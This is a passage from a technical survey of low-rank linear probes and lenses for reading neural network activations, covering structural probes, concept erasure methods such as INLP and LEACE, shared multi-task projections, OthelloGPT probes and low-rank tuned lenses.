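matches their tree distance. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two, averaged over all pairs of words in each sentence. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and there is a geometric reason why they suit trees. If every link has its own perpendicular direction of length 1, and each word sits at the sum of the links between it and the root, then the squared distance between any two words is exactly the number of links between them.

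To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning took the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of the true links this recovered, ignoring direction. These are the results with a square B, which has no rank limit:

| Activations or baseline | Links recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
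| Linking each word to its neighbour | 48.9 |
| Untrained recurrent network on ELMo's embeddings | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Hewitt and Manning then varied k. For all three trained models, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, although the activations have 768 or 1,024. At k = 64, B has a sixteenth as many weights as a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. They wondered why three different models needed about the same rank but left the question open.

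The target may partly explain the result. The perpendicular arrangement uses n − 1 dimensions for a sentence of n words, and no exact arrangement can use fewer, so a 40-word sentence needs 39 dimensions for an exact fit, whichever network produced the activations. Recovering the links only requires roughly correct distances, so this does not determine the rank precisely, but it does mean the result partly reflects the geometry of trees.

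Pimentel and colleagues object that the rank comparison left out simple baselines such as an arbitrary code for each word. Word identity is unlikely to explain the result, since ELMo's context-free embeddings recovered only 26.8% of the links even at full rank. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but they were testing the narrower claim that one linear map makes distances in the activations match distances in the tree.

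### How many dimensions linguistic properties need

Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest subspace that encodes a property, whether linearly or not. They trained a projection to r dimensions together with a small non-linear probe on the projected activation. They tried every r from 1 to 32 and then powers of two, and reported the smallest r whose accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the best.

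The tasks were part-of-speech tags, the labels of dependency links (such as "subject") and the links themselves. Each had a control task with random labels. The table gives accuracy and the number of dimensions for three of the eight layers they tested:

| Layer | Tags: real | Tags: control | Link labels: real | Link labels: control | Links: real | Links: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 1 | 93%, 5 | 88%, 256 | 93%, 3 | 40%, 512 | 84%, 13 | 82%, 17 |
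| BERT 1 | 84%, 5 | 80%, 128 | 88%, 6 | 43%, 256 | 71%, 17 | 80%, 9 |
| BERT 12 | 85%, 10 | 68%, 256 | 88%, 6 | 20%, 24 | 76%, 20 | 65%, 11 |

Across all eight layers, probes needed 4 to 10 dimensions for tags, 3 to 6 for link labels and 11 to 21 for links. The controls for tags and link labels needed between 24 and 512 dimensions, which Hernandez and Andreas take as evidence that low dimensionality is specific to linguistic properties. Training also matters, since in layer 1 of an untrained BERT, probes for tags needed 14 dimensions to reach an accuracy of only 72%.

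The comparison with the controls has some weaknesses. In every BERT layer, the control for links needed fewer dimensions than the real task. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that this control is too easy because it has only three labels. The probe's hidden layer was the same size as its input, so lowering r also removed hidden units, which makes memorising random tags harder. The 5-point tolerance is also easier to meet when no probe does well. For example, the control for link labels on BERT's last layer needed only 24 dimensions, but its accuracy was 20%.

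Hernandez and Andreas also replaced the non-linear probe with a linear one of the same rank. They conclude that the encodings are low-dimensional but partly non-linear. Their results support this for links, where the linear probe was 2 to 10 points worse, and less strongly for link labels, where it was 1 to 4 points worse. For tags, the two probes differed by at most a point on every layer.

**Nested subspaces.** Hernandez and Andreas searched the subspace for all tags for a smaller one that distinguishes only kinds of verb, with every other word labelled "not applicable". They then searched that subspace for a smaller one for present-tense verbs, and did the same for nouns and proper nouns. In many layers the verb and noun subspaces had about half as many dimensions as the subspace for all tags, but BERT's layers 0, 1 and 4 had no such subspace for nouns. Some nesting is expected, because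 merging labels can't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and a task with fewer distinctions usually needs fewer dimensions.

A subspace of 10 dimensions can still draw on every neuron. Hernandez and Andreas removed neurons one at a time from the input to a trained 10-dimensional probe on BERT, always choosing the one whose removal reduced performance least. For tags, they could cut the neurons from 768 to 512 without significantly reducing accuracy. For link labels, accuracy began to fall immediately. They did not retrain the probe or search all combinations, so a smaller set of neurons might suffice.

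**Interventions.** To test whether BERT uses these subspaces, they removed a 4-dimensional noun subspace or a 3-dimensional verb subspace from the last layer's activation at a masked word. The sentences tested grammatical agreement, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay." Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the correct form of the subject ("author" over "authors") but hardly affected its choice of verb. Removing the verb subspace did the reverse. BERT still predicted a noun in the subject position after they removed the noun subspace, with the total probability of nouns falling only from 0.85 to 0.82.

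This crossed pattern is good evidence that BERT's output depends on these particular directions. But the intervention was on the last layer, just before the word-prediction step, so it doesn't show that earlier layers compute agreement in the same subspaces.

### What a small sufficient rank shows

If a rank-5 probe is as accurate as an unrestricted one, 5 directions are enough to read the property from the activations, but the network may store it in more. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example in which the activation h = (y, y) contains the same yes/no value twice. A rank-1 probe can read y perfectly from either coordinate alone.

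A low-rank probe can work even if the network has no special low-dimensional code. For example, 45 well-separated groups can be arranged in a circle in two dimensions. If the average activations of the 45 groups are linearly independent, some linear map sends those averages to these positions. The rank a probe needs then depends on how widely the activations spread around their group averages.

A natural way to count the directions that carry a property is to remove them one by one. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for deleting information such as gender from word vectors. For a yes/no property it works as follows:

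1. Train a linear probe and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

A linear classifier initially separated male-associated from female-associated word vectors with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, although a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

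Later work showed that the number of rounds greatly overstates how many directions one has to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched for the projection that leaves the best possible linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. They tested it on BERT activations of short biographies, where always guessing the more common gender was right 53.5% of the time:

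| Removed from BERT's activations | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| 1 direction, INLP | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| 100 directions, INLP | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| 1 direction, adversarial method | 52.5 | 78.9 |

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear edit makes a property unreadable to linear probes exactly when it removes all covariance between the activations and the labels. For a yes/no property, that covariance lies along a single direction, the difference between the average yes and no activations. This is why one direction can be enough for a probe. For K classes, the covariance spans at most K − 1 directions.

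INLP takes longer because a probe's weight vector usually points in a different direction from the difference of averages. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give an example with a signal S and independent noise N, where the label is yes if S is positive. If the activation is (S, N), the probe uses the first coordinate, and removing it leaves only noise. If the activation is instead (S + N, N), it holds the same information, but the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −1), which cancel the noise. Removing that direction leaves S + 2N, which still partly predicts the label, so INLP needs another round. Removing the difference of averages, which is the first coordinate, would have left only N.

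The number of rounds therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the property. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, a target with two underlying dimensions in an eight-dimensional space took 2 removals when they only rotated the coordinates, but all 8 in each of 200 versions where they also stretched the space. Standardising activations stretches the space too, so it can change the count. When the procedure measured angles using the activations' covariance, it took 2 removals every time.

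The smallest number of directions that must be removed to erase y can also differ from the number of copies of y. In the example with h = (y, y), the difference between the class averages points equally along both coordinates, so removing that one direction deletes both copies.

### Removing a direction and refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a probe's direction inside a running network doesn't show whether the network uses the property the probe predicts, because the deletion usually leaves that property in place. Researchers often run this test and take a large drop in the network's accuracy as a sign that it uses the property, and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. In the example with two copies of y, deleting the first coordinate ruins the network's output if later layers use that coordinate and has no effect if they use the other one. In both cases, a newly trained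 probe can still predict y.

The paper tested this on several types of small network, trained on the parity of a string of bits, the composition of permutations and the nesting depth of brackets. After it removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy (on a scale where guessing scores 0) in 58 of 60 cases. Refitted probes still recovered accuracy after it removed all K − 1 directions that the original probe could use.

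It then used INLP to remove many directions and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random ones. For parity and permutations, INLP cost the networks 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, compared with at most 4% for random directions. Deleting single directions had cost at most 4.9%, so the paper concludes that the networks had relied on these representations all along. (Its appendix gives larger single-direction drops for parity, of about 19% for one network type and 32% for another, which would make the reversal less stark.)

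The random comparison shows that the amount of deletion alone does not explain the damage on these two tasks. But INLP removed an average of 66 to 100 of 128 dimensions, and by the theorem in *LEACE*, removing one would have been enough to hide parity from linear probes. The other dimensions may have carried other information the networks needed. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection that removed only the difference between the class averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less. Removing only the targeted property, then refitting a probe to confirm the removal worked, would therefore be a cleaner test of whether a network needs that property.

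For bracket depth, INLP removed the maximum of 100 directions from every type of network, but removing 100 random directions was also destructive. Removing 32 INLP directions reduced the transformer's above-chance accuracy by 83%, while removing 32 random directions reduced it by 4%. In one run on parity, however, a new probe scored no better than chance after INLP removed 23 directions, but the network still solved the task as well as before.

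Refitting also matters when the removed subspace comes from somewhere other than the probe. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied subspaces that supposedly contain the language of a prompt. They averaged the activations of four language models on mathematics problems in each of eleven languages, and took the 10 directions along which these averages differ. They then removed those directions and tested linear probes for language in two ways. A frozen probe kept the weights it had learned before the removal, and a retrained probe learned new ones afterwards:

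| Model | Frozen probe (%) | Retrained probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 100.0 |

Before the removal, every probe scored 100%, and guessing gives about 9%. Retrained probes stayed above 99.7% in every setting, including the removal of 100 directions by a related method, so the frozen probes' failure in three of the models does not show that the language information had gone. The failure was also not specific to language, because removing the top 10 principal components, which Punglia and colleagues computed without language labels, reduced frozen accuracy in the same three models to between 18.6 and 36.4%.

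This is compatible with the theorem in *LEACE* that removing 10 directions is enough to remove all differences between 11 averages. Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on competition problems but tested the probes on grade-school problems, where the averages probably differ in slightly different directions. That would leave enough for a new probe to find.

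## Sharing one projection among many probes

A rank limit has no effect on a single yes/no probe, but it can restrict a group of them. If 100 probes must all read the same 10 directions, those directions can't be fitted separately for each probe. The labels for all 100 tasks then help determine the directions, which is useful when each task has few labels.

### The construction and its weight count

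Suppose T probes read the same layer. A shared projection P is an r × d matrix, and probe t also has a private vector vₜ of length r. Its score is

sₜ = vₜ·(Ph) + bₜ

Training adjusts P and the private vectors together. T separate probes on d dimensions have dT weights, while the shared version has r(d + T). With 100 probes, 4,096 dimensions and r = 10, sharing reduces the number of weights from 409,600 to 41,960. P accounts for 40,960 of these, and each additional probe adds only 10.

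Stacking the probes' weight vectors as rows gives a T × d matrix of rank at most r. It factors in the same way as a K-class probe's weight matrix, but each row is for a different task and may have its own dataset.

Sharing a projection P limits overfitting only if the number of tasks, T, exceeds the projection's dimension, r. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove for linear regression that if r is at least T, there is an optimal solution in which every task has the weights it would have learned alone, because P can store each task's own direction. Ten probes that share a 10-dimensional projection can therefore overfit as badly as ten separate ones.

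### Reduced-rank regression

When all T tasks label the same examples and the loss is squared error, this construction is a classical method called reduced-rank regression. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Anderson. It has an exact solution:

1. Fit each task separately by least squares.
2. Put the fitted values in a table with one row per example and one column per task.
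3. Find the r combinations of tasks that account for most of the table (its top r singular vectors).
4. Project the fitted weights onto those combinations.

This truncates the predictions rather than the weights, so it avoids the problem with truncating a trained weight matrix. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (2025) also cites Mukherjee and Zhu's version with a ridge penalty.

Bunea and colleagues bound the error of the fitted values. If the labels have noise of variance σ² and the training activations span q dimensions, the total squared error is, up to constant factors, at most

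dropped signal + σ² r(q + T)

Separate least-squares fits have a noise term of σ²qT. With 300 prompts, 100 tasks and r = 10, q is 300, so sharing lowers the noise term from 30,000σ² to about 4,000σ². The bound covers only the 300 training prompts. Adding labels for those prompts averages out noise, but learning about directions that their activations do not span requires new prompts.

The theory also suggests how to choose r. Noise alone gives the table of fitted values a largest singular value of at most about σ(√q + √T), which is 27σ in this example, so Bunea and colleagues keep only the components whose singular values are clearly larger.

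The number of weights is an imperfect measure of capacity here too. A rank-r matrix of this shape has r(d + T − r) free parameters, but the fitting procedure also uses the labels to search for the best r directions. *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression* (Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues, 2012) measures capacity by how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the labels, and finds that this measure can differ significantly from the parameter count.

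### How the tasks jointly pay for the projection

The projection in the earlier example has 40,960 weights, far more than one task's 300 labels can determine. But 1,000 such tasks sharing the projection have 300,000 labels for 50,960 weights in total. With separate probes, each task would still have 300 labels for 4,096 weights, however many tasks there were.

Ando and Zhang (2005), in *A Framework for Learning Predictive Structures from Multiple Tasks and Unlabeled Data*, make this argument in general form: every task's data is evidence about the shared structure, so many small tasks can determine it accurately. Their predictor also gives each task a private weight vector over all the dimensions:

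sₜ = wₜ·h + vₜ·(Ph)

Penalising wₜ lets a probe rely mostly on the shared directions but still use others if they greatly improve its fit to the labels. Unlabelled data can also supply extra tasks, such as predicting a hidden part of the input from the rest.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse what happens when a new task reuses a projection learned from T earlier ones. With n₁ examples per earlier task and n₂ for the new one, the new task's excess error scales as

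dr/(n₁T) + r/n₂

compared with d/n₂ for learning it alone. The first term is the cost of estimating P, which all n₁T earlier examples share. The second is the cost of the r private weights. Take d = 4,096, r = 10, 100 earlier tasks with 10,000 examples each, and 300 examples for the new task. The two terms are 0.04 and 0.03, against 13.7 without sharing. These are rates without constants or logarithms, so they indicate only that the gain can be large.

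The result requires the true weight vectors of all tasks, including the new one, to lie in a common r-dimensional space. The earlier tasks must also cover that space fairly evenly. A hundred probes for slightly different kinds of sentiment may share a good projection, but that projection may not contain a direction for tense. The earlier inputs must also vary in every direction in which the new inputs vary. Du and colleagues prove similar benefits for a nuclear norm limit on the stacked weights, so the shared space doesn't need a fixed dimension.

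Earlier theory required more tasks. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, assume only that tasks are drawn at random from a common source. Their guarantee that sharing beats separate learning requires far more than r²d tasks (409,600 for r = 10 and d = 4,096). They acknowledge that their estimates are loose. In their simulations with 50 dimensions, sharing helped with at most 150 tasks, mainly when each task had few examples.

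The same simulations suggest that it is safer to set r too high than too low. Using 5 dimensions when the tasks shared 2 made the results slightly worse, but using 2 when they shared 5 made them much worse. Maurer and colleagues also find that sharing a projection helps little when the inputs already have about r effective dimensions. This would apply to activations with most of their variance in a few directions.

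*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) bounds the number of examples needed to reach error ε on T tasks that share a d × r projection. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is (rT + dr³)/ε². Each additional task adds only r/ε² examples, but the term for the projection, dr³/ε², is r² times larger than its dr weights would suggest.

### When an unrelated task does harm

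If r is smaller than T, choosing shared directions that suit one task can worsen the fit on another. Wu and colleagues prove that when linear regressions share their inputs, the best P keeps the r strongest components of the tasks' combined fitted labels. Suppose three tasks share one direction, their labels have equal variance, and separate linear probes could fit all of them perfectly. Two tasks have identical labels, and the third's are uncorrelated with them. With the optimal P, the first two probes still fit perfectly, but the third can do no better than predict its average label. If the third task's labels had more than twice the variance of either other task's, the third probe would fit perfectly and the other two could only predict their average.

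Tasks that need nearly the same direction can still interfere if their inputs differ. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the true weight vectors of two tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their inputs varied mainly in different directions. Adding a little data from one task worsened predictions on the other, and only larger amounts helped.

They also trained a text network on six classification tasks, either separately or with all layers but the last shared. These are the accuracies in percent:

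| Task | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (SST) | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Movie reviews (MR) | 76.4 | 96.0 |
| Customer reviews | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Opinion polarity | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Type of question | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Accuracy on question classification, which has little to do with sentiment, fell by 7 points. The average rose from 82.6 to 86.8 according to these rows, although the paper prints 85.1. But the large gains on the two movie-review tasks may partly reflect leakage, since SST was built from the same collection of sentences as MR. Over the other four tasks, the average fell from 84.3 to 83.5. Comparing each task with a separately trained, well-regularised probe would reveal harm to a single task that an average can hide.

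### Tensor-product probes on OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is the network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's can be read from its activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses OthelloGPT to test a stricter kind of sharing. The activations have 512 dimensions, so a separate three-way linear probe for each of the 64 squares gives 192 directions and 98,304 weights. These probes are 99% accurate.

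Their tensor-product probe does not learn an independent direction for each pair of square and "colour" (their word for the three states). It learns a vector u of length 52 for each square, a vector f of length 2 for each colour, and one linear map M that turns an activation into a 52 × 2 matrix B. The score for a square and a colour is

s = uᵀBf, where B = M(h)

All squares share the same three colour vectors, and all colours share the same 64 square vectors. The probe has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 weights, 57.5% as many as the separate probes. Both this probe and the separate probes are about 99% accurate.

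The score is linear in h despite the product in the formula, because u and f are fixed after training. All 192 scores depend on h only through the 104 numbers in B, so the stacked weight matrix has rank at most 104. A three-class probe never needs a rank above 2, so 128 directions are enough to represent separate probes for all 64 squares without loss. A tensor-product probe with square vectors of length 64 can give each square its own two dimensions, in which case it is equivalent to a set of separate probes.

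Lee and colleagues compared their tensor-product probe with a truncated version of the separate probes' weight matrix. At rank 80, the truncated matrix has about as many weights as the tensor-product probe, but it was only 85% accurate. It needed rank 120, and about 1.5 times as many weights, to reach 99%. They take this as evidence of structure beyond low rank.

The comparison doesn't establish this. It matches the number of weights but not the rank, since the tensor-product probe can have rank 104. Truncation can also do worse than training a probe at the same rank. Lee and colleagues don't report training a low-rank probe directly, so 85% is only a lower bound on what rank 80 can achieve. A shared projection of rank 104 can match the tensor-product probe, because it can represent the same weights.

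The saving in weights also shrinks after removing redundant ones, meaning those that can change without affecting any prediction:

| Probe | Weights stored | Weights without redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear probes | 98,304 | 65,536 |
| Shared projection, rank 104 | 73,216 | 55,744 |
| Tensor-product probe, 52 × 2 | 56,582 | 53,872 |

By this count, the tensor form uses only 1,872 fewer weights (about 3%) than an ordinary rank limit of 104. Overfitting was not much of a concern either way, because the probes had 295,699 training examples.

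High accuracy is also weak evidence that the network itself has shared structure. Lee and colleagues built synthetic activations by giving each pair of square and colour an independent random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. A tensor-product probe was also 99% accurate on these activations, although the vectors had no shared structure.

The geometry of the learned square vectors is better evidence. For OthelloGPT, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variance in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% with the random codes and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. Real game positions therefore account for some of the geometry, but OthelloGPT's activations add to it.

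**Interventions.** Lee and colleagues also used the probes to edit the network's representation of the board. In each of 1,000 held-out positions, they chose an occupied square and either changed its colour or emptied it. With the tensor-product probe, they replaced that square's old colour vector with the new one in B and mapped the change back to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions had almost no errors, even with several edits at once. However, they tried ten strengths for each edit in each test position, so the error rate is optimistic if they kept the best one. Ordinary linear probes did about equally well, so the interventions are evidence for the directions that both kinds of probe found, but not for the tensor form in particular. Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that OthelloGPT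 computes tensor products.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network stores the board in any other directions. At layer 5, linear probes were 99.4% accurate. Removing a square's two directions reduced a retrained probe's accuracy to 33%, no better than chance. The paper concludes that the representation is unique, but removing a probe's direction can delete several copies at once, as in the earlier example where h = (y, y).

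### Sharing a rotation

Probes can also share a set of axes without sharing a small space. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, apply this to the structural probe, which predicts distances in a parse tree from distances between projected activations. Any projection matrix splits into a rotation, a scaling of each axis and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't change distances, so the predicted distance between two words is

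‖a ⊙ V(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where V is the first rotation, a holds the scale of each axis, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Several tasks can share V while each learns its own a. Axes with a scale near zero drop out, so each task finds its own rank.

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained these probes on BERT-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, for eight tasks. The tasks were to predict the distances between words and the depth of each word in four structures: the parse tree, WordNet's tree of word meanings, the order of words in the sentence, and random trees as a control. Sharing V reduces the number of weights from about 8.4 million to 1,056,768. Because a rotation has fewer free parameters than a general matrix, the paper's formula gives 531,968 free parameters, although the paper prints 523,766.

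They scored each probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Selectivity here is the average correlation on the three real structures, minus that on the random trees. They measured the latter on training data, where it shows memorisation:

| Probe | Real structures | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary structural probes | 0.896 | 0.673 |
| Rotation and scaling, each task separate | 0.891 | 0.713 |
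| Rotation shared by distance and depth | 0.886 | 0.718 |
| Rotation shared by all distances or all depths | 0.886 | 0.699 |
| Rotation shared by all eight tasks | 0.883 | 0.726 |

Most of the gain in selectivity came before any sharing. For a single task, the new form can express the same distances as the old one, so that part of the gain must come from training rather than from lower capacity. Sharing had a small and inconsistent effect.

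Joint training made it possible to compare the axes that different tasks use. In layer 16, the probe for parse-tree distance used 126 axes and the probe for WordNet distance used 131, and they had none in common. Random sets of those sizes would share about 16. Limisiewicz and Mareček caution that this separates two particular tree structures, not syntax and meaning in general. Even so, a small projection shared by these two tasks would have little common structure to use and would have to split its dimensions between them.

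## Low-rank maps that predict a network's later states and outputs

A lens is an extreme case of a shared projection. It scores every token in a language model's vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, using one trained map. The vector for each token comes from the model and stays fixed. The training targets also come from the model, so data is almost unlimited. The main reasons to limit a lens's capacity are therefore the compute it needs and the risk that it computes something the model has not yet computed at that layer.

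### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To predict the next token, a transformer normalises the last layer's activation, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix W_U with one row per token, and applies softmax. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same step to GPT-2's intermediate activations:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

This logit lens has no trained weights. The final activation is hₗ plus whatever the remaining layers add, so the lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

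The method works reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the method's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the method systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas those of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

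There are two likely reasons. The later layers add something that isn't zero on average, and the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine map at each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Aₗ is a d × d matrix and bₗ is a constant vector. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution P and the lens's distribution Q:

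KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and large when the model gives a token a high probability and the lens gives it a low one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the lens gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 nats.

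Belrose and colleagues trained each map on about 65.5 million tokens. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, that is about 16,000 training examples per dimension, compared with 0.07 for a label probe trained on 300 prompts. The target for each example is also a distribution rather than a single label.

Keeping the unembedding matrix fixed reduces the number of weights to train. With 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, a dense map for one layer has 16.8 million weights, while a new unembedding matrix for that layer would have 205 million. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix for each layer took longer and often gave worse predictions.

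They also argue that training a lens to match the model's output does not reward it for learning information the model lacks, whereas a label probe can memorise its labels. But the output depends on all the model's layers, so the loss does reward a lens for predicting what later layers will compute.

### How much rank a lens needs

Pettyjohn and colleagues wanted lenses at many points in large models, where dense maps become very expensive. Their method, OmniLens, uses the map

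Aₗ = I + UV

where I is the identity and UV is a correction of rank at most r, stored as two thin matrices. With the constant vector, a lens has 2dr + d parameters instead of d² + d. If r were 0, the result would be a logit lens with a constant shift.

They tested nine ranks on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The table gives the KL divergence from the model's output, in nats, and how often each lens had the same top token as the dense lens:

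| Rank | Weights (% of dense) | Mean KL | Last-layer KL | Same top token, mean (%) | Same top token, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.037 | 0.076 | 47.2 | 83.7 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.799 | 0.055 | 57.0 | 85.9 |
| 64 | 16.7 | 0.600 | 0.043 | 70.3 | 88.8 |
| 128 | 33.3 | 0.574 | 0.040 | 74.6 | 90.0 |
| 384 | 100 | 0.539 | 0.036 | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| Dense | 100 | 0.543 | 0.041 | | |

Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend rank 64 because higher ranks bring modest gains. The KL on held-out text fell with every increase in rank, even without a weight penalty, so there is no sign of overfitting. Using a low rank here saves memory but does not improve predictions on new text.

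The agreement columns measure similarity to the dense lens, not accuracy. The rank-384 lens matched the model slightly better than the dense lens did, yet the two lenses had the same top token only 79.3% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement at rank 64 may therefore be between lenses that match the model about equally well.

Both the low-rank and dense lenses did worst in the early layers. At rank 64, the KL averaged 1.02 over the first four layers, and the first layer's lens had the same top token as the dense lens only 56.7% of the time. Raising the rank to 384 lowered the KL for those four layers only to 0.93. Most of the model's computation happens after these layers, and a single linear map can't reproduce all of it.

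The choice of training loss can matter more than the rank. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every token takes a lot of memory, so Pettyjohn and colleagues also tried a loss that compares only the model's 512 most probable tokens. At rank 64, this raised the KL for the first four layers from 1.02 to 1.63. Cutting the rank to 4 with the full loss raised it only to 1.48. The shortened loss ignores any probability the lens gives to other tokens. Estimating that ignored part from a random sample of 512 more tokens lowered the early layers' KL to 1.07, but raised the last layer's from 0.043 to 0.067.

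Low-rank maps save the most parameters and memory in large models. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 rank-64 lenses on the 80-layer LLaMA-3.3-70B. The lenses had 509 million parameters in total and needed 6.1 GB of memory for the weights and optimizer state. Dense maps would have had 32.35 billion parameters and needed 388 GB.

They also checked whether low-rank lenses can still detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. The detector looks for unusual patterns in the lens's predictions across layers. The mean AUROC was 0.997 on five tasks where Belrose and colleagues had found near-perfect detection with the tuned lens. This was an easy test, since a simple distance measure on one middle layer's activations had scored 1.00 on all five tasks in the earlier study.

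### Why truncating a dense lens loses accuracy

Low-rank lenses work even though the dense solution is not close to low-rank. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the best rank-64 approximation of the dense lens's correction, Aₗ − I, kept only 59% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). Truncating the correction to rank 64 raised the last-layer KL by 54%, whereas a lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the dense lens. That 7% gap is smaller than the variation among dense lenses trained with three different random seeds, whose KL ranged from 0.039 to 0.049.

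As with label probes, the largest weights are not always the ones that matter most for predictions. Truncating a map to a lower rank can even remove all the information it predicts, when another map of that rank would predict it exactly. Suppose the two coordinates of every activation are equal, so h = (t, t), and the map should return (t, t). The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) does this. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so truncating it to rank 1 keeps 90% of the sum of their squares. But the truncated matrix sends every activation to (0, 0), because the larger singular value belongs to the direction (1, −1), in which these activations never vary. The matrix with ½ in all four entries also has rank 1, and it returns (t, t) exactly.

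The effect is milder with real activations because they vary at least a little in every direction. A lens only has to be accurate on activations that the model produces, which vary much more in some directions than in others, and only in ways that affect the output. Normalisation removes most information about an activation's length, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. Many weights in a dense lens therefore have little effect on its predictions, but they all count towards its energy. Training at rank 64 can leave them out and use only directions that reduce the KL.

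Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, describe dense lens maps as "intrinsically low-rank", based on their spectra in several model families. This seems to conflict with the 59% figure, although the two papers studied different models. The conflict matters little for choosing a rank, because a dense lens's spectrum is a poor guide to what a lens trained at low rank can do. Both papers found that lenses trained at low rank work well. Trimigno and colleagues' lenses had over 95% fewer parameters than dense lenses, on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

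### Maps from one layer to a later one

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, predict a later activation instead of the model's output:

ĥₗ₊ₖ = T hₗ + b

*Jump to Conclusions* fitted dense maps of this kind. Szablewski and Masiak varied the rank of T and the distance k to find out how much information the residual stream carries forward linearly. They used Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They fitted the maps with ridge or similar penalties and limited the rank by truncation.

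They first measured how well the maps predicted individual features. Each feature is one of many directions that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, learns from the activations. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. At layer 10, maps from one or four layers earlier predicted many features with an R² above 0.95. Fewer features were predictable when the maps spanned more layers, or at layer 20. A poster by Szablewski and Masiak reports that in deeper layers, linear transport starts to increase again beyond a certain point.

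A poor prediction suggests that the layers in between computed the feature non-linearly. But these maps use only the same token's earlier activation, so attention may instead have brought the feature from another token.

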